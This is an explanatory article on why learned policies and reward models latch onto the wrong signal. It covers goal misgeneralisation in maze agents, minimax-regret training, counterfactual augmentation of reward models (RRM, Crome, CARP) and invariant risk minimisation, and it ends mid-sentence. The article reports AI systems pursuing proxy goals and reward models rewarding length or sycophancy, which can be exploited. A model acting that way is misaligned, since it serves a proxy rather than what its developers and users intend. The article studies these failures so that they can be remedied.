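The invented example of the car with the brake light shows how much the unlabelled data matter. Suppose the developers are deciding between two rules, following the camera and copying the light, and ask the expert about steps where the rules differ. The table gives the result for 1,000 steps from each of three sources.

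| Source of the steps | Steps on which the rules differ | Camera right | Light right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expert driving | 164 | 72 | 92 |
| The cloned car driving, light always off | 260 | 180 | 80 |
| A coin setting the light | 500 | 450 | 50 |

Labels from the expert's own drives support the light rule, so more of them would only make the developers more confident in the wrong rule. Labels from the cloned car's drives support the camera rule, and the coin gives much clearer evidence for it. If the car had a perfect camera and lacked only recordings of steps where the two rules differ, a single label from such a step would show which rule is right. DivDis is best suited to this case, because its heads can differ only if several rules fit the training data about equally well.

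### Average return and worst-case regret

A policy can also learn a proxy goal when the reward function is correct. In a new setting, the policy then stays competent but pursues the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study a mouse that searches mazes for cheese, which in training is nearly always in the top-left corner. They call a maze "distinguishing" if a mouse could perfectly pursue the proxy goal of reaching the corner and still earn less than the maximum true reward.

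Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 999 of 1,000 training mazes and finding it earns 1 point. A mouse that always runs to the corner, and misses the cheese in the remaining maze, averages 0.999 points, while a perfect mouse averages 1. Training never reaches the exact optimum, so it may well stop at the corner-running policy. That policy's average regret, or shortfall from the best possible return, is only 0.001, but its worst regret in any one maze is 1, so training that minimises the worst regret cannot stop there.

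Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove both parts of this claim. Let α be the share of distinguishing mazes in training and β their share in deployment. Let C be an amount of true reward that an agent perfectly pursuing the proxy can lose in any distinguishing maze, and let ε be the shortfall from the optimum allowed in training.

- If α is no larger than ε, some policy within ε of the best average return in training pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment, and falls short of the best true return there by more than βC.
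- Every policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret comes within ε of the best true return in deployment, whatever the mixture of mazes.

The result about average return shows only that a bad outcome is possible, since it does not model which policy training would find. The result about regret is a guarantee. It holds because the mouse can see the whole maze, so one policy can be optimal in every maze and the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. When part of the situation is hidden, like the hazard in the example of the car with the 90% camera, the guarantee weakens by the amount of regret that no policy could avoid.

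Nobody can check every maze, so a second program, the adversary, searches for high-regret mazes for the policy to train on. The experiments compared two adversaries against domain randomisation, the usual method, which draws training mazes from a fixed mixture. One adversary, PLR⊥, replays the highest-regret mazes it has drawn from the mixture. The other, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to the mazes it keeps. The three tasks were finding cheese that was usually in the corner, finding cheese that was usually on a dish, and collecting keys to open chests. In the third task, keys were scarce in training and plentiful in the test, so the proxy goal was to hoard them.

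The team varied the share of distinguishing mazes from 0.001% to 10%. With domain randomisation, the policy learned the true goal only when the share reached about 10% in the corner and key tasks, and about 1% in the dish task. In the corner task, every regret-based method succeeded at 1%, and some succeeded at lower shares. When ACCEL had the exact best return for each maze, it succeeded in all three tasks at every share from 0.001% to 10%. But computing that return required a program that could solve the mazes, and developers seldom have such a program for tasks that need machine learning.

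### When no situation reveals the difference

All these remedies assume that developers can produce the distinguishing situations before deployment. When the share of distinguishing mazes was zero, PLR⊥ had none to replay, and ACCEL's ordinary edits never changed whether a maze was distinguishing. ACCEL could still succeed if Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that moved the cheese. Developers don't need to know which proxy the policy will learn, but their simulator must be able to vary the feature that separates the true goal from that proxy.

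A situation that separates the true goal from its proxy may also occur without the reward model being able to detect it. When Tien and colleagues hid the food from the feeding robot's reward model, the success rate fell from 0.973 to 0.040. The robot brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food on the way. (The paper does not explain why 0.973 is far above the 0.603 it reports for Feeding in its main results, but the fall would be large from either figure.) A policy trained on the true reward still succeeded 99% of the time with the food hidden from it in the same way, so the policy did not need to see the food. No choice of comparisons would have helped the reward model, because without seeing the food it could not tell a full spoon from an empty one.

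Giving a reward model all the relevant information may not be enough either. In Itch Scratching, the model's inputs included all the positions and forces that define a scratch, but it still failed with more data, a larger network and no distractors. Performance improved sharply once researchers added an input that recorded whether a scratch had just happened.

### When the feedback is wrong

The comparisons in the distinguishing situations also have to be labelled correctly, because even a few wrong labels can make the trained policy much worse. Tien and colleagues simulated a rater who chose between runs with the Bradley–Terry probabilities instead of always picking the better one. Fewer than 3% of the labels were wrong, mostly on pairs of nearly equal quality. The reward model's test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels, but the policies trained on it did far worse. In some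 of these experiments, adding more comparisons from the same rater made the results even worse. Validation accuracy did not reveal the problem, since a reward model that scored 99.5% led to worse behaviour than one that scored 98.5%.

Methods that get more information from each answer also introduce more errors when an answer is wrong. Suppose IMPEC has sorted 30 runs and a new run is better than all of them. If the first question compares it with the middle run and the person answers wrongly, the new run ends up in the lower half of the list, and the method records about 15 worse runs as better than it. Chen and colleagues kept the noise in their experiments fairly low and name sensitivity to noise as a limitation.

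Minimax regret has a similar weakness, because the adversary has to estimate regret. Without a program that solves the mazes, Abdel Sadek and colleagues estimated regret as the best return the policy had ever achieved in a maze minus its current average. If the policy has never found the good strategy, this estimate is close to zero in the mazes where the true regret is high. That seems to have happened in the key task, where a policy that hoards keys seldom earns a high return by luck. ACCEL with this estimate did worse there than domain randomisation.

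An error in the reward function would be more serious. If the function wrongly rewarded the mouse for reaching an empty corner in one maze in 1,000, the mistake would barely affect training on average return. An adversary, however, would keep choosing that maze until the mouse learned to go to the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in rare cases but acknowledge that it may not be. Minimax regret therefore suits tasks where success is easy to check even in odd situations, such as whether the mouse found the cheese. It is riskier with a learned reward model, which is least reliable in situations that its training data rarely covered.

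### Asking for help after deployment

If no situation available in training distinguishes the true goal from its proxy, the system can ask for help when it later meets one that does. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention this alternative, citing a 2024 paper by Trinh and colleagues on agents that detect when they are in an unfamiliar situation and accept a penalty to ask an expert for the best action.

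It is hard to know when to ask for help, because a situation can separate the true goal from its proxies without looking unfamiliar. The hypothetical car that never brakes encounters only two combinations of inputs, "light off, camera clear" and "light off, camera hazard". Together they make up 80% of its training data, so a detector that looks for new inputs would never trigger a request for help.

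Disagreement between rival rules is a better trigger for asking the expert in this case. If the car acted on its own when the light and the camera agree and asked the expert when they differ, it would match the expert on about 99% of steps, compared with 90% for the camera rule alone, and it would ask on about 17% of steps. But the expert would have to watch the road throughout and answer each question within a single time step, which is almost as much work as driving. Asking is more practical when questions are rare and the system can safely pause for an answer.

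## Counterfactual examples for training reward models

Text is easier to alter than a robot's behaviour. If the better answer is also the longer one in every recorded comparison, a developer can add a mistake to the long answer to create a comparison in which the shorter answer is better. Researchers call the altered answer a counterfactual example.

The approach took its present form in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019). Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of about 2,500 film reviews while keeping them coherent and making no unnecessary changes. One worker changed "worst" to "wildest" in "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Both versions described a sports film, so words about the genre no longer predicted the verdict. The table shows how well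 a small neural network then judged whether a review was positive.

| Reviews used for training | Accuracy on original reviews | Accuracy on rewritten reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| Rewritten | 62.5% | 89.1% |
| Both | 81.7% | 92.0% |

The middle row shows that a network trained only on rewritten reviews did badly on the originals, so the rewriting had introduced its own patterns. The workers who rewrote the reviews also disagreed about what to change. When two workers rewrote the same review, their edits overlapped by only 25.5% on average, and by 16.2% in the longest reviews.

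### Counterfactuals, interventions and edits

A strict counterfactual concerns a single case. At one recorded step in the invented brake-light example, there was a hazard, the light was on and the expert braked. The expert would still have braked at that moment if the light had been off, because this expert looks only at the hazard. An intervention concerns a whole population, as when a coin flip sets the light at every step. An edited example is a piece of data, such as the recorded image with the light painted out and the label "brake" copied from the original. It matches the strict counterfactual only if the editor changed nothing else and the label is still right.

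A strict counterfactual also includes whatever follows from the change. A reviewer who had liked the film might have written more about it, so the counterfactual review could be longer as well as more positive. An editor who avoids unnecessary changes keeps the length similar, which helps to separate length from opinion. But very small edits can be too simple to teach a model much. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer et al., 2022) used a language model to make larger, more natural changes, and in some settings the resulting data improved sentiment classifiers more than hand-edited reviews did.

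Edited examples would fix the car's behavior, at least in theory. Suppose the developers copy each of the 1,000 recorded steps, switch the light in the copy and keep the expert's action. In the combined data, the expert brakes on 69% of steps with a "hazard" reading and 3% of steps with a "clear" reading, whether the light is on or off. The best rule is now to follow the camera, and the car can learn it without more driving or questions to the expert. But the developers had to decide for themselves that the light doesn't matter. If they had switched the camera reading in the copies instead, the best rule would be to follow the light, and the car would never brake.

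### How reward models come to favour length and flattery

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong et al., 2024) points out that if the longer answer wins 80% of the comparisons, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by counting words. It doesn't have to use the prompt, because both answers are always on topic. Bold type, bullet points, emojis and agreement with the user's existing beliefs (sycophancy) can also work as cues.

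Such correlations arise in two ways. Careful writers may produce answers that are both correct and long, in which case their care is a confounder. Raters may also like long or flattering answers, in which case length or flattery causes the recorded preference without making the answer better. Kaushik and colleagues define a spurious association as one due to confounding, which excludes correlations caused by rater bias. When raters are biased, asking them to compare edited answers would reproduce their bias, so the labels for those answers have to come from another source.

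### Borrowing answers from other prompts

Liu and colleagues get new labels without editing any text. In their causal graph, a pair of answers affects the recorded preference through how much better one answer responds to the prompt, and through artefacts such as length, which depend on the answers alone. If these two factors always rise and fall together, ordinary comparisons can't show whether artefacts affect the preference.

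Their method, RRM (for "robust reward model"), draws two other prompts at random for each prompt and borrows their answers. That makes six answers and 15 possible pairs, which simple rules label:

- The two answers written for the prompt keep their original label.
- An answer written for the prompt beats a borrowed answer, which gives eight pairs.
- Two borrowed answers tie, which gives six pairs.

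The reward model takes the prompt and both answers as input and outputs the probability that one answer is better, so it can be trained to output one half for a tie. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. Judging answers by length now works badly because a borrowed answer is equally likely to be longer or shorter, so the longer answer wins only about 53% of the nine pairs that have a winner.

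Liu and colleagues claim that these data remove all influence of artefacts. However, a reward model could fit every new pair by scoring off-topic answers zero and on-topic answers by their length. That rule would still get 80% of the original pairs right. The borrowed answers force the model to use the prompt, but none of the new pairs compares a longer on-topic answer with a shorter one that is just as good.

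### Editing one attribute at a time

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh et al., 2025) introduces Crome, a method that uses a language model to write new on-topic comparisons. Crome assumes that an answer's true quality depends only on the prompt and the answer's causal attributes, such as accuracy, and not on spurious attributes, such as length. This dependence should stay the same if other people write and rate the answers, while the correlations with spurious attributes may change.

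1. A language model lists five attributes that determine the quality of an answer to the prompt.
2. For each attribute, it makes the winning answer worse in that respect and the losing answer better. Each edited answer forms a pair with its own original, and the better version wins.
3. Existing pairs of answers get an unrelated prompt and the label "tie".
4. A filter removes pairs that an ordinary reward model already labels correctly with confidence.

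The loss adds a term for ties to the usual Bradley–Terry term:

L = −Σ log σ(R(winner) − R(loser)) − (λ/2) Σ [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)]

Here R is the score, d is the difference between the scores of two tied answers, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), and the experiments set λ to 1. A tied pair adds 0.69 to the loss when its scores are equal and 1.13 when they are two points apart. (The paper prints the tie term with the opposite sign, which would drive the scores apart, but its text makes the intention clear.)

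One published example starts with a request for a table of two potential causes of global warming. The winning answer explains how greenhouse gases and changes in land use warm the planet, and adds that there are other causes. The losing answer leaves out most of the explanation and refers to a "Table 1" that isn't there. The language model listed the causal attributes, from most to least important, as accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness. The table below gives the original pair, eight of the ten edits, and a tie made with an invented prompt.

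| Pair | What changed | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Winning and losing answers | Nothing | Original winner |
| Winning answer, less accurate | Gases "make the sky brighter" instead of trapping heat | Unedited answer wins |
| Winning answer, less clear | No account of how each cause warms the planet | Unedited answer wins |
| Winning answer, worse format | The table becomes running text | Unedited answer wins |
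| Winning answer, less concise | Padding and repetition | Unedited answer wins |
| Losing answer, more accurate | Explains how gases and darker land hold heat | Edited answer wins |
| Losing answer, more complete | Adds an effect of deforestation and a note on other causes | Edited answer wins |
| Losing answer, better format | Gains an opening line | Edited answer wins |
| Losing answer, more concise | Loses the table's headings | Failed the automatic check |
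| Winning and losing answers, with a question about boiling eggs | Only the prompt | Tie |

Several of these edits also changed the length. The more accurate answer is longer because explaining a mechanism takes words, and the less clear one is shorter. A reward model trained only on such edits could learn to reward length. The tie pairs should prevent this, because when the longer and shorter versions both appear under the question about eggs, neither is rewarded for its length. In the experiments, every version of Crome with tie pairs did better than the version without them.

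But the unrelated prompts leave the same loophole as RRM. Srivastava and colleagues explain that the ties teach a reward model to reward bullet points only when the content is relevant, so the model still rewards bullet points in relevant answers. On-topic pairs, such as the one in which the longer, padded answer loses, do more to close the loophole. The team also tried on-topic ties, made by rewriting the losing answer to match the winner's content while keeping its own style. These ties made the reward model most robust to rewording, but ties with unrelated prompts gave better accuracy on a standard benchmark.

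Srivastava and colleagues also prove that, under idealised conditions, the error in the learned reward grows only logarithmically with the number of spurious attributes. But one condition is that changing a causal attribute never changes a spurious one, so the theorem doesn't cover the problem that made the tie pairs necessary.

### Several answers to one prompt

In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) leave the preference data unedited. Their method, CARP, assumes that an answer combines the intention behind the prompt with artefacts independent of that intention. They collected 20,000 prompts with four answers each, three of them from different language models, and trained a decoder to predict a numerical representation of the prompt from a representation of the answer. Because the four answers to a prompt differ in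 style, the decoder does best by relying on what they have in common.

The decoder's squared error, s, is low when the answer makes the prompt easy to recover. It enters the loss for the reward model as

L = −Σ log σ(R(winner) − R(loser) + k[s(winner) − s(loser)])

where k sets its weight. With a perfect fit, the new reward equals the ordinary reward minus k times s. In effect, CARP penalises answers that stray from the prompt.

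The decoder scored the original answer above a longer or more flattering rewrite in 87.7% of 300 cases. Between answers that people had preferred and rejected, it favored the preferred one only 48.7% of the time, about the same as guessing. Lu and colleagues take this as evidence that the score adds something the preference labels lack. It also means the score measures relevance but is a poor measure of quality, so a wrong answer that stays on topic can score well. Their independence assumption is also doubtful, because people who ask for a list usually get bullet points, which then help the decoder recover the prompt.

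### Benchmarks and policies

RewardBench measures how often a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score in four categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. Liu and colleagues report that RRM raised the average from 80.6% to 84.2%. The other two teams each trained their own version of RRM for comparison. All the reward models in the table build on the same 9-billion-parameter language model, but the teams used different training data.

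| Team | Reward model | Average accuracy | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | Ordinary | 81.2% | 77.5% |
| | RRM | 82.5% | 74.7% |
| | Crome | 87.8% | 87.1% |
| Lu and colleagues | Ordinary | 83.1% | 89.7% |
| | RRM | 84.4% | 81.0% |
| | CARP | 85.4% | 88.2% |

Crome's gain is the largest, and most of it comes from safety and reasoning. It also kept more of its accuracy on reWordBench, which repeats the RewardBench comparisons with paraphrases, typing errors and other changes that should not matter. Crome scored 72.7% there, against 64.7% for RRM and 60.0% for the ordinary model. But on held-out comparisons of the kind used in training, Crome scored 74.0% and the ordinary model 74.6%, so a developer who looked only at this usual validation score would have chosen the ordinary model.

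CARP's advantage is smaller and may be overstated, because Lu and colleagues report the version with the best-performing k. Safety accuracy fell because the decoder treats refusals as off-topic. Lu and colleagues had already switched off the extra term for the most extreme such pairs, about 7% of the training data.

Only the RRM paper used its reward model to train policies, through direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The policy's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, rose from 7.27 to 8.31 out of 10, and its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval-2 rose from 33.5% to 52.5%. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also found that mixing in random answers from other prompts was effective.

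Crome and CARP used a weaker test called best-of-N, in which an unchanged language model writes N answers and the reward model picks one. With eight answers, CARP raised the length-adjusted win rate from 48.3% to 49.9% and left the ordinary win rate at 41.0%. With 32 answers, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice in 45.5% of cases and RRM's choice in 22.0%.

Crome's safety results are less reassuring. As the number of answers to choose from rose from 2 to 32, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 32.8% to 42.1% with the ordinary reward model and from 32.2% to 39.4% with Crome, so Crome slowed the decline in safety but didn't prevent it. Training a policy can optimize a reward much more strongly than choosing among 32 answers does, so these figures don't show that Crome would remain effective during training.

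### Editing what a robot sees

Robot developers can edit images for the same purpose. In *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025) started with 200 recordings of real robot tasks. An image editor changed the background or lighting in the first frame of a recording. A video generator then applied the change to the rest of the clip and to all the camera views, guided by the outlines in the original so that the movements stayed the same. The recorded actions served as labels for the edited clips. This is safer than relabelling text, since a change of background, such as a new tablecloth, shouldn't change how to fold a shirt.

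A pretrained policy called π₀ picked up a toy against a new background in 5% of trials after training only on real clips, and in 85% after training on both real and edited clips. In familiar surroundings, adding the edited clips raised its success rate from 40% to 70%. Each figure comes from 20 trials.

However, more edits were not always better. Tong and colleagues varied the mixture and measured how far a policy's predicted cloth-folding movements were from the recorded ones.

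| Edited clips per 100 real clips | Error in unfamiliar scenes | Error in familiar scenes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0700 | 0.0021 |
| 100 | 0.0010 | 0.0036 |
| 200 | 0.0010 | 0.0034 |
| 300 | 0.0242 | 0.0037 |
| 400 | 0.0015 | 0.0037 |
| 500 | 0.0018 | 0.0048 |

Tong and colleagues attribute the jump at 300 to a loss of "information fidelity", meaning that a model no longer learns the same thing from the real and edited clips. To predict the jump before training, they extract features from the clips and divide the average along the main direction of variation by the spread. This ratio also collapsed at 300. But the error and the ratio both partly recovered at 400, which is odd if 300 marks a limit, and one unlucky training run could produce the same jump in error. The method selected 100 edited clips, close to the best mixture. The robot trials don't show how much that choice contributed, since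 they compared it only with using no edited clips. Tong and colleagues also warn that visual glitches and impossible motion in generated video can become new nuisance variables.

### What an edit takes for granted

Crome needs a complete list of causal attributes, because it makes no edits for an attribute that the list omits. The list also has to change with the prompt. Format, a standard example of a spurious attribute, mattered in the global warming example because the user had asked for a table. Length can matter too, when a question needs a thorough answer or the user wants a short one. Lu and colleagues tested for length bias with pairs of answers that differed in length but had the same content. The ordinary reward model scored the shorter answer higher in 24.6% of pairs, and CARP did so in 48.0%. CARP's result is an improvement and close to indifference, but a reader who gains nothing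 from the extra words would always want the shorter answer. Agreement with the user can also matter, because a good answer agrees with a user who is right.

Nor can developers easily list everything that a reward model might exploit. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models on 1,203 matched pairs of good answers and answers designed to exploit the scoring, and found severe failures in particular categories. Its analysis suggests that these weaknesses involve many directions in a model's internal representation and not a few surface cues. Crome has an advantage here because it needs no list of spurious attributes. (Some other reward models split their internal representation to keep quality apart from the rest.)

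The edits must also change only what they are supposed to change. In the global warming example, the edit for accuracy also removed the reference to the missing table, which the language model had counted under clarity and format. The padded answer contradicts itself about whether cleared land reflects more or less sunlight, so it is less accurate as well as less concise. A language model made both edits, and both passed an automatic check that also relied on a language model. Srivastava and colleagues cite earlier research in which rewriting made text more formal or removed its web formatting.

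A reward model could learn to reward or penalize the editor's habits. Crome offers some protection because edited answers win some pairs and lose others, so a general preference for the editor's style doesn't help the model predict which answer wins. Habits that appear only when the editor improves an answer would still be rewarded. Crome's lead over RRM on reWordBench fell from 8.0 points to 3.2 when the smaller Gemma-3-27B replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash as the editor, so more than half of the lead depended on the editor. Srivastava and colleagues take the remaining lead as a sign that the method does more than pass on the editor's knowledge, which seems fair.

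Finally, the new pairs need correct labels. RRM assumes that even the rejected answer to a prompt is acceptable. If a prompt asks how to build a weapon and the rejected answer explains how, RRM ranks that answer above a polite refusal borrowed from another prompt. This may be why RRM's safety accuracy fell in the table, although it rose in another of Srivastava and colleagues' tests, where the reward model scored each answer separately. Crome's edited answers can repeat mistakes in the originals. The winning answer on global warming claims that cleared land reflects less sunlight, but fields usually reflect more than the forests they replace. The "less accurate" version claims instead that the land becomes smoother, and it is hard to say which claim should win.

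### The cost of the extra pairs

Kaushik and colleagues paid crowd workers 65 cents to rewrite a review, which took about five minutes. Srivastava and colleagues started with about 60,000 comparisons and generated roughly ten times as many edited pairs, plus about 60,000 ties. At the crowd workers' pace and pay, 600,000 edits would take 50,000 hours and cost $390,000. A language model makes that many edits affordable, though each edit still takes one model call to write and another to check.

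After filtering, Crome's training set was about 3.5 times its original size, so roughly 150,000 of the 660,000 new pairs survived. The filter keeps a pair if the ordinary reward model's predicted probability is more than 0.2 away from the label. This saves training time but also tends to keep mislabelled pairs, because a sound reward model will disagree with a wrong label. If 5% of the new pairs were mislabelled and the filter kept them all, they would make up about 22% of the surviving pairs. Tien and colleagues found that a much smaller share can badly harm the trained policy. People could check a random sample of the surviving pairs before training. Kaushik and colleagues paid 15 cents per check for a similar task, so checking 1,000 pairs at that rate would cost $150.

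## Learning relations that hold across environments

To edit an example, a developer has to know which attributes matter. A developer who doesn't know, but has data from several environments, each collected under different conditions, can look for relations that are the same in all of them. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) gives the example of a classifier that recognises cows. If cows stand on grass in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another, the link between "cow" and "green background" varies while the link between "cow" and the animal's shape does not, so the classifier should not rely on the background. Developers usually shuffle all their data together before training, which loses the information about which links vary between environments.

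### Why a stable relation may point to a cause

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) starts from a principle economists used in the 1940s. The distribution of a target given *all* of its direct causes stays the same when something interferes with the other variables. On Pearl's farm, for example, the chance of a slippery pavement given both the rain and the sprinkler is the same in a wet year as in a dry one. The chance given the sprinkler alone differs between the two years because it leaves out the rain, which is also a cause.

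Invariant causal prediction searches for causes by looking for relations that stay the same across environments. It predicts the target from every possible subset of the inputs and discards any subset whose relation to the target differs between environments. It then reports only the inputs that appear in all the remaining subsets. The user doesn't need to know what changed between the environments, but the number of subsets doubles with each added input, and 20 inputs already have more than a million.

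Invariance indicates causes only under certain assumptions. The inputs must include all the direct causes, and whatever changes between environments must not act on the target or on a hidden confounder. The environments must also differ enough that non-causal relations change between them. If the environments are all identical, every subset of the inputs can pass the invariance test, and the method reports no causes.

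### The brake light on three roads

Suppose the developers of the invented car record the same expert on two more roads. The camera is still right 90% of the time.

| | First road | Second road | Third road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a hazard persists | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Chance that a hazard appears | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Steps with a hazard | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| Chance of braking, light on | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
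| Chance of braking, light off | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Chance of braking, camera reads "hazard" | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.32 |
| Chance of braking, camera reads "clear" | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Hazards are equally common on the first two roads but come and go faster on the second. The chance of braking when the light is on falls from 0.80 to 0.40, while the chance when the camera reads "hazard" stays at 0.69. An invariance test on these two roads therefore rejects the light and keeps the camera, without anyone having to identify the light as the nuisance variable.

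Pooling the recordings and training as usual would be less reliable. If half the data comes from each road, the expert brakes on exactly half of the steps where only the camera signals a hazard, so braking whenever the camera signals a hazard fits the data as well as waiting for both signals. If slightly more of the data came from the first road, the car would again learn to wait for the light before braking.

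On the third road, hazards last as long as on the first but are much rarer. The camera relation falls to 0.32, so neither input has the same relation to braking on all three roads. The camera itself has not changed. What stays fixed is the chance of a "hazard" reading *given* a hazard, because the reading is an effect of the hazard. The learner needs the reverse, which also depends on the share of steps with a hazard, h:

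P(hazard | "hazard" reading) = 0.9h / (0.9h + 0.1(1 − h))

Changing h violates the assumption about hidden confounders, because the hazard is a hidden confounder. If the learner could see the hazard directly, it would find that the expert brakes for every hazard on every road.

A developer with data from only the first and third roads could be badly misled. The light relation barely changes between them, while the camera relation falls by more than half. A strict test with enough data would reject both inputs, but a more tolerant test would keep the light.

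### Invariance as a training objective

Testing subsets of inputs doesn't work for images, where no single pixel is a cause. Arjovsky and colleagues instead train a network to compute its own features. In invariant risk minimisation (IRM), Φ is the part of the network that turns an input into features, w is the final classifier that turns features into a prediction, and R_e is the average error in environment e. The method solves

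minimise Σ R_e(w ∘ Φ), provided that w is the best classifier on top of Φ in every environment

This rules out features that would need a different classifier in each environment. As the condition is hard to enforce exactly, the practical version replaces it with a penalty:

Σ [ R_e(Φ) + λ × (slope of R_e(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ]

Here w is a number that multiplies the network's output, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The slope is zero if scaling the output slightly up or down would not reduce the error in that environment. Consider a model that sees only the brake light and trains on equal amounts of data from the first two roads. It learns to brake with probability 0.60 when the light is on. This is too low for the first road and too high for the second, so scaling the output up would reduce the error on the first road and scaling it down would reduce the error on the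 second. Both slopes therefore add to the penalty. For a model that uses the camera reading, the same scaling works on both roads.

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, penalise differences in error directly. One version of their method, V-REx, minimises

Σ R_e + β × variance of the R_e

where β is the weight of the penalty. On the first two roads, braking only when both signals agree is wrong on 6% and 14% of steps. Following the camera is wrong on 10% of both. The averages are equal, so any positive β favours the camera.

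The other version, MM-REx, minimises the worst error over weighted combinations of the environments, in which the weights add up to one but some may be negative. If the lowest weight allowed is −0.5, the rule that needs both signals gets a score of 1.5 × 14% − 0.5 × 6% = 18%, and the camera rule gets 10%. In this example, 18% is the error that the two-signal rule would have on a road where hazards persist and appear with the same probability, 0.2, so that the light carries no information. Training therefore prepares the model for a road more extreme than either of the recorded ones, which is why the method's name includes the word "extrapolation".

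Requiring equal errors can penalise the correct rule when some environments are noisier than others. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, with random noise of variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The correct rule, which predicts Y from X₁, is the same in both environments, but its squared errors are 10 and 20, so V-REx penalises it. A rule that relies mostly on the effect, X₂, can have a squared error just below 1 in both. IRM does not penalise the correct rule, because no other coefficient for X₁ would do better in either environment.

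### The coloured digits

The standard test of these methods is Colored MNIST, handwritten digits that Arjovsky and colleagues coloured red or green. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a classifier that uses only shape can't exceed 75% accuracy. Colour matches the label for 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test environment.

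| Method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Minimising the worst training environment's error | 88.9% | 22.3% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| V-REx | 71.5% | 68.7% |
| MM-REx | 72.4% | 66.1% |
| Plain training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

IRM and both versions of risk extrapolation came close to the model trained without colour. However, Krueger and colleagues note that some of these results used settings tuned on the test environment, which a developer facing unknown conditions couldn't do. Ordinary validation would not have helped, since it would have selected the classifier that scored 87.4%.

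Results depend heavily on the choice of settings. Krueger and colleagues also made harder versions in which classes, digits or shades of colour were more common in one training environment than the other. They tried 340 random combinations of settings at each level of imbalance. At strong imbalance, IRM never beat guessing, and V-REx beat it in only 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of the trials in the three versions.

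### Proofs that the objective can fail

Colored MNIST has one nuisance variable and two training environments. Real images have many more nuisance variables, and *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows that IRM needs more environments as the number of these variables grows. In the paper's model, some features have a fixed relation to the label, and others have a relation that varies between environments. If the observations are a linear mixture of these features, IRM's best solution uses only the features with a fixed relation if and only if there are more environments than varying features. This holds even with unlimited data from each environment.

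With too few environments, IRM can choose a combination of nuisance variables over the true cause. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1, and each feature equals y times some strength, plus independent noise of variance 1. One nuisance variable has strength 2 in the first environment and 1 in the second, and another has strength 1 and then 2. Their sum has strength 3 in both environments, so the best classifier based on the sum is the same in both and satisfies the invariance constraint. If the true cause has strength 1 in both, predicting from it gives an error rate of 16%, while predicting from the sum gives 1.7%. Both predictors are invariant across the two environments, so IRM selects the sum because its error is lower. A third environment in which both nuisance variables had strength 1 would show that the sum is not invariant, since its strength there would be 2.

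The non-linear case is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that ignores the varying features when they look like those of a training environment and otherwise uses them as plain training would. With 1,000 varying features, it can differ from the ideal predictor on fewer than one training example in ten trillion, so its penalty is close to zero. But if the correlations reverse in a sufficiently different environment, it can be wrong in at least about 97.5% of cases. This proves that the objective allows such a predictor, but it doesn't show that training would find it. The same results apply to risk extrapolation and several related methods.

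Arjovsky and colleagues found that their guarantee needs more environments as the number of inputs grows, though two were often enough in their experiments. Krueger and colleagues' proof for linear systems needs three different interventions on every input.

### When plain training does as well

Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) reached a more favourable conclusion about IRM in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* by separating the reasons environments differ. Under pure covariate shift, some inputs become more or less common, but the chance of each label given the full input stays the same. Plain training and IRM then approach the same correct answer and need about the same amount of data. When a hidden confounder links an input to the label, or when the input is an effect of the label (an "anti-causal" variable), plain training stays biased even with infinite data, while IRM can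 get arbitrarily close to the right rule.

This doesn't contradict the failure proofs, because the guarantee assumes enough sufficiently different environments. It also covers only linear and polynomial relations. For a polynomial of degree p in n inputs, the number of environments has to grow in proportion to nᵖ, or roughly 100 for a quadratic in ten inputs. The data requirement is steep too, since halving the distance to the right rule takes up to 16 times as many examples. (Ahuja and colleagues later corrected an error in the proof of the linear case, and report that the main findings stand.)

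IRM and plain training performed similarly on a version of Colored MNIST with covariate shift, and IRM did better on the confounded and anti-causal versions. With a confounder, IRM's error rate was 0.45, which is far below the 0.7 for plain training but only slightly below the 0.5 for guessing.

On more realistic data, the advantage mostly disappears. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a test suite with seven datasets, nine methods and three ways of choosing settings, for *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They argued that a method is incomplete without a way to choose its settings, and found that carefully implemented plain training matched or beat every alternative. Krueger and colleagues then ran V-REx on the four datasets that needed the least compute, using only data from the training environments to choose settings. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

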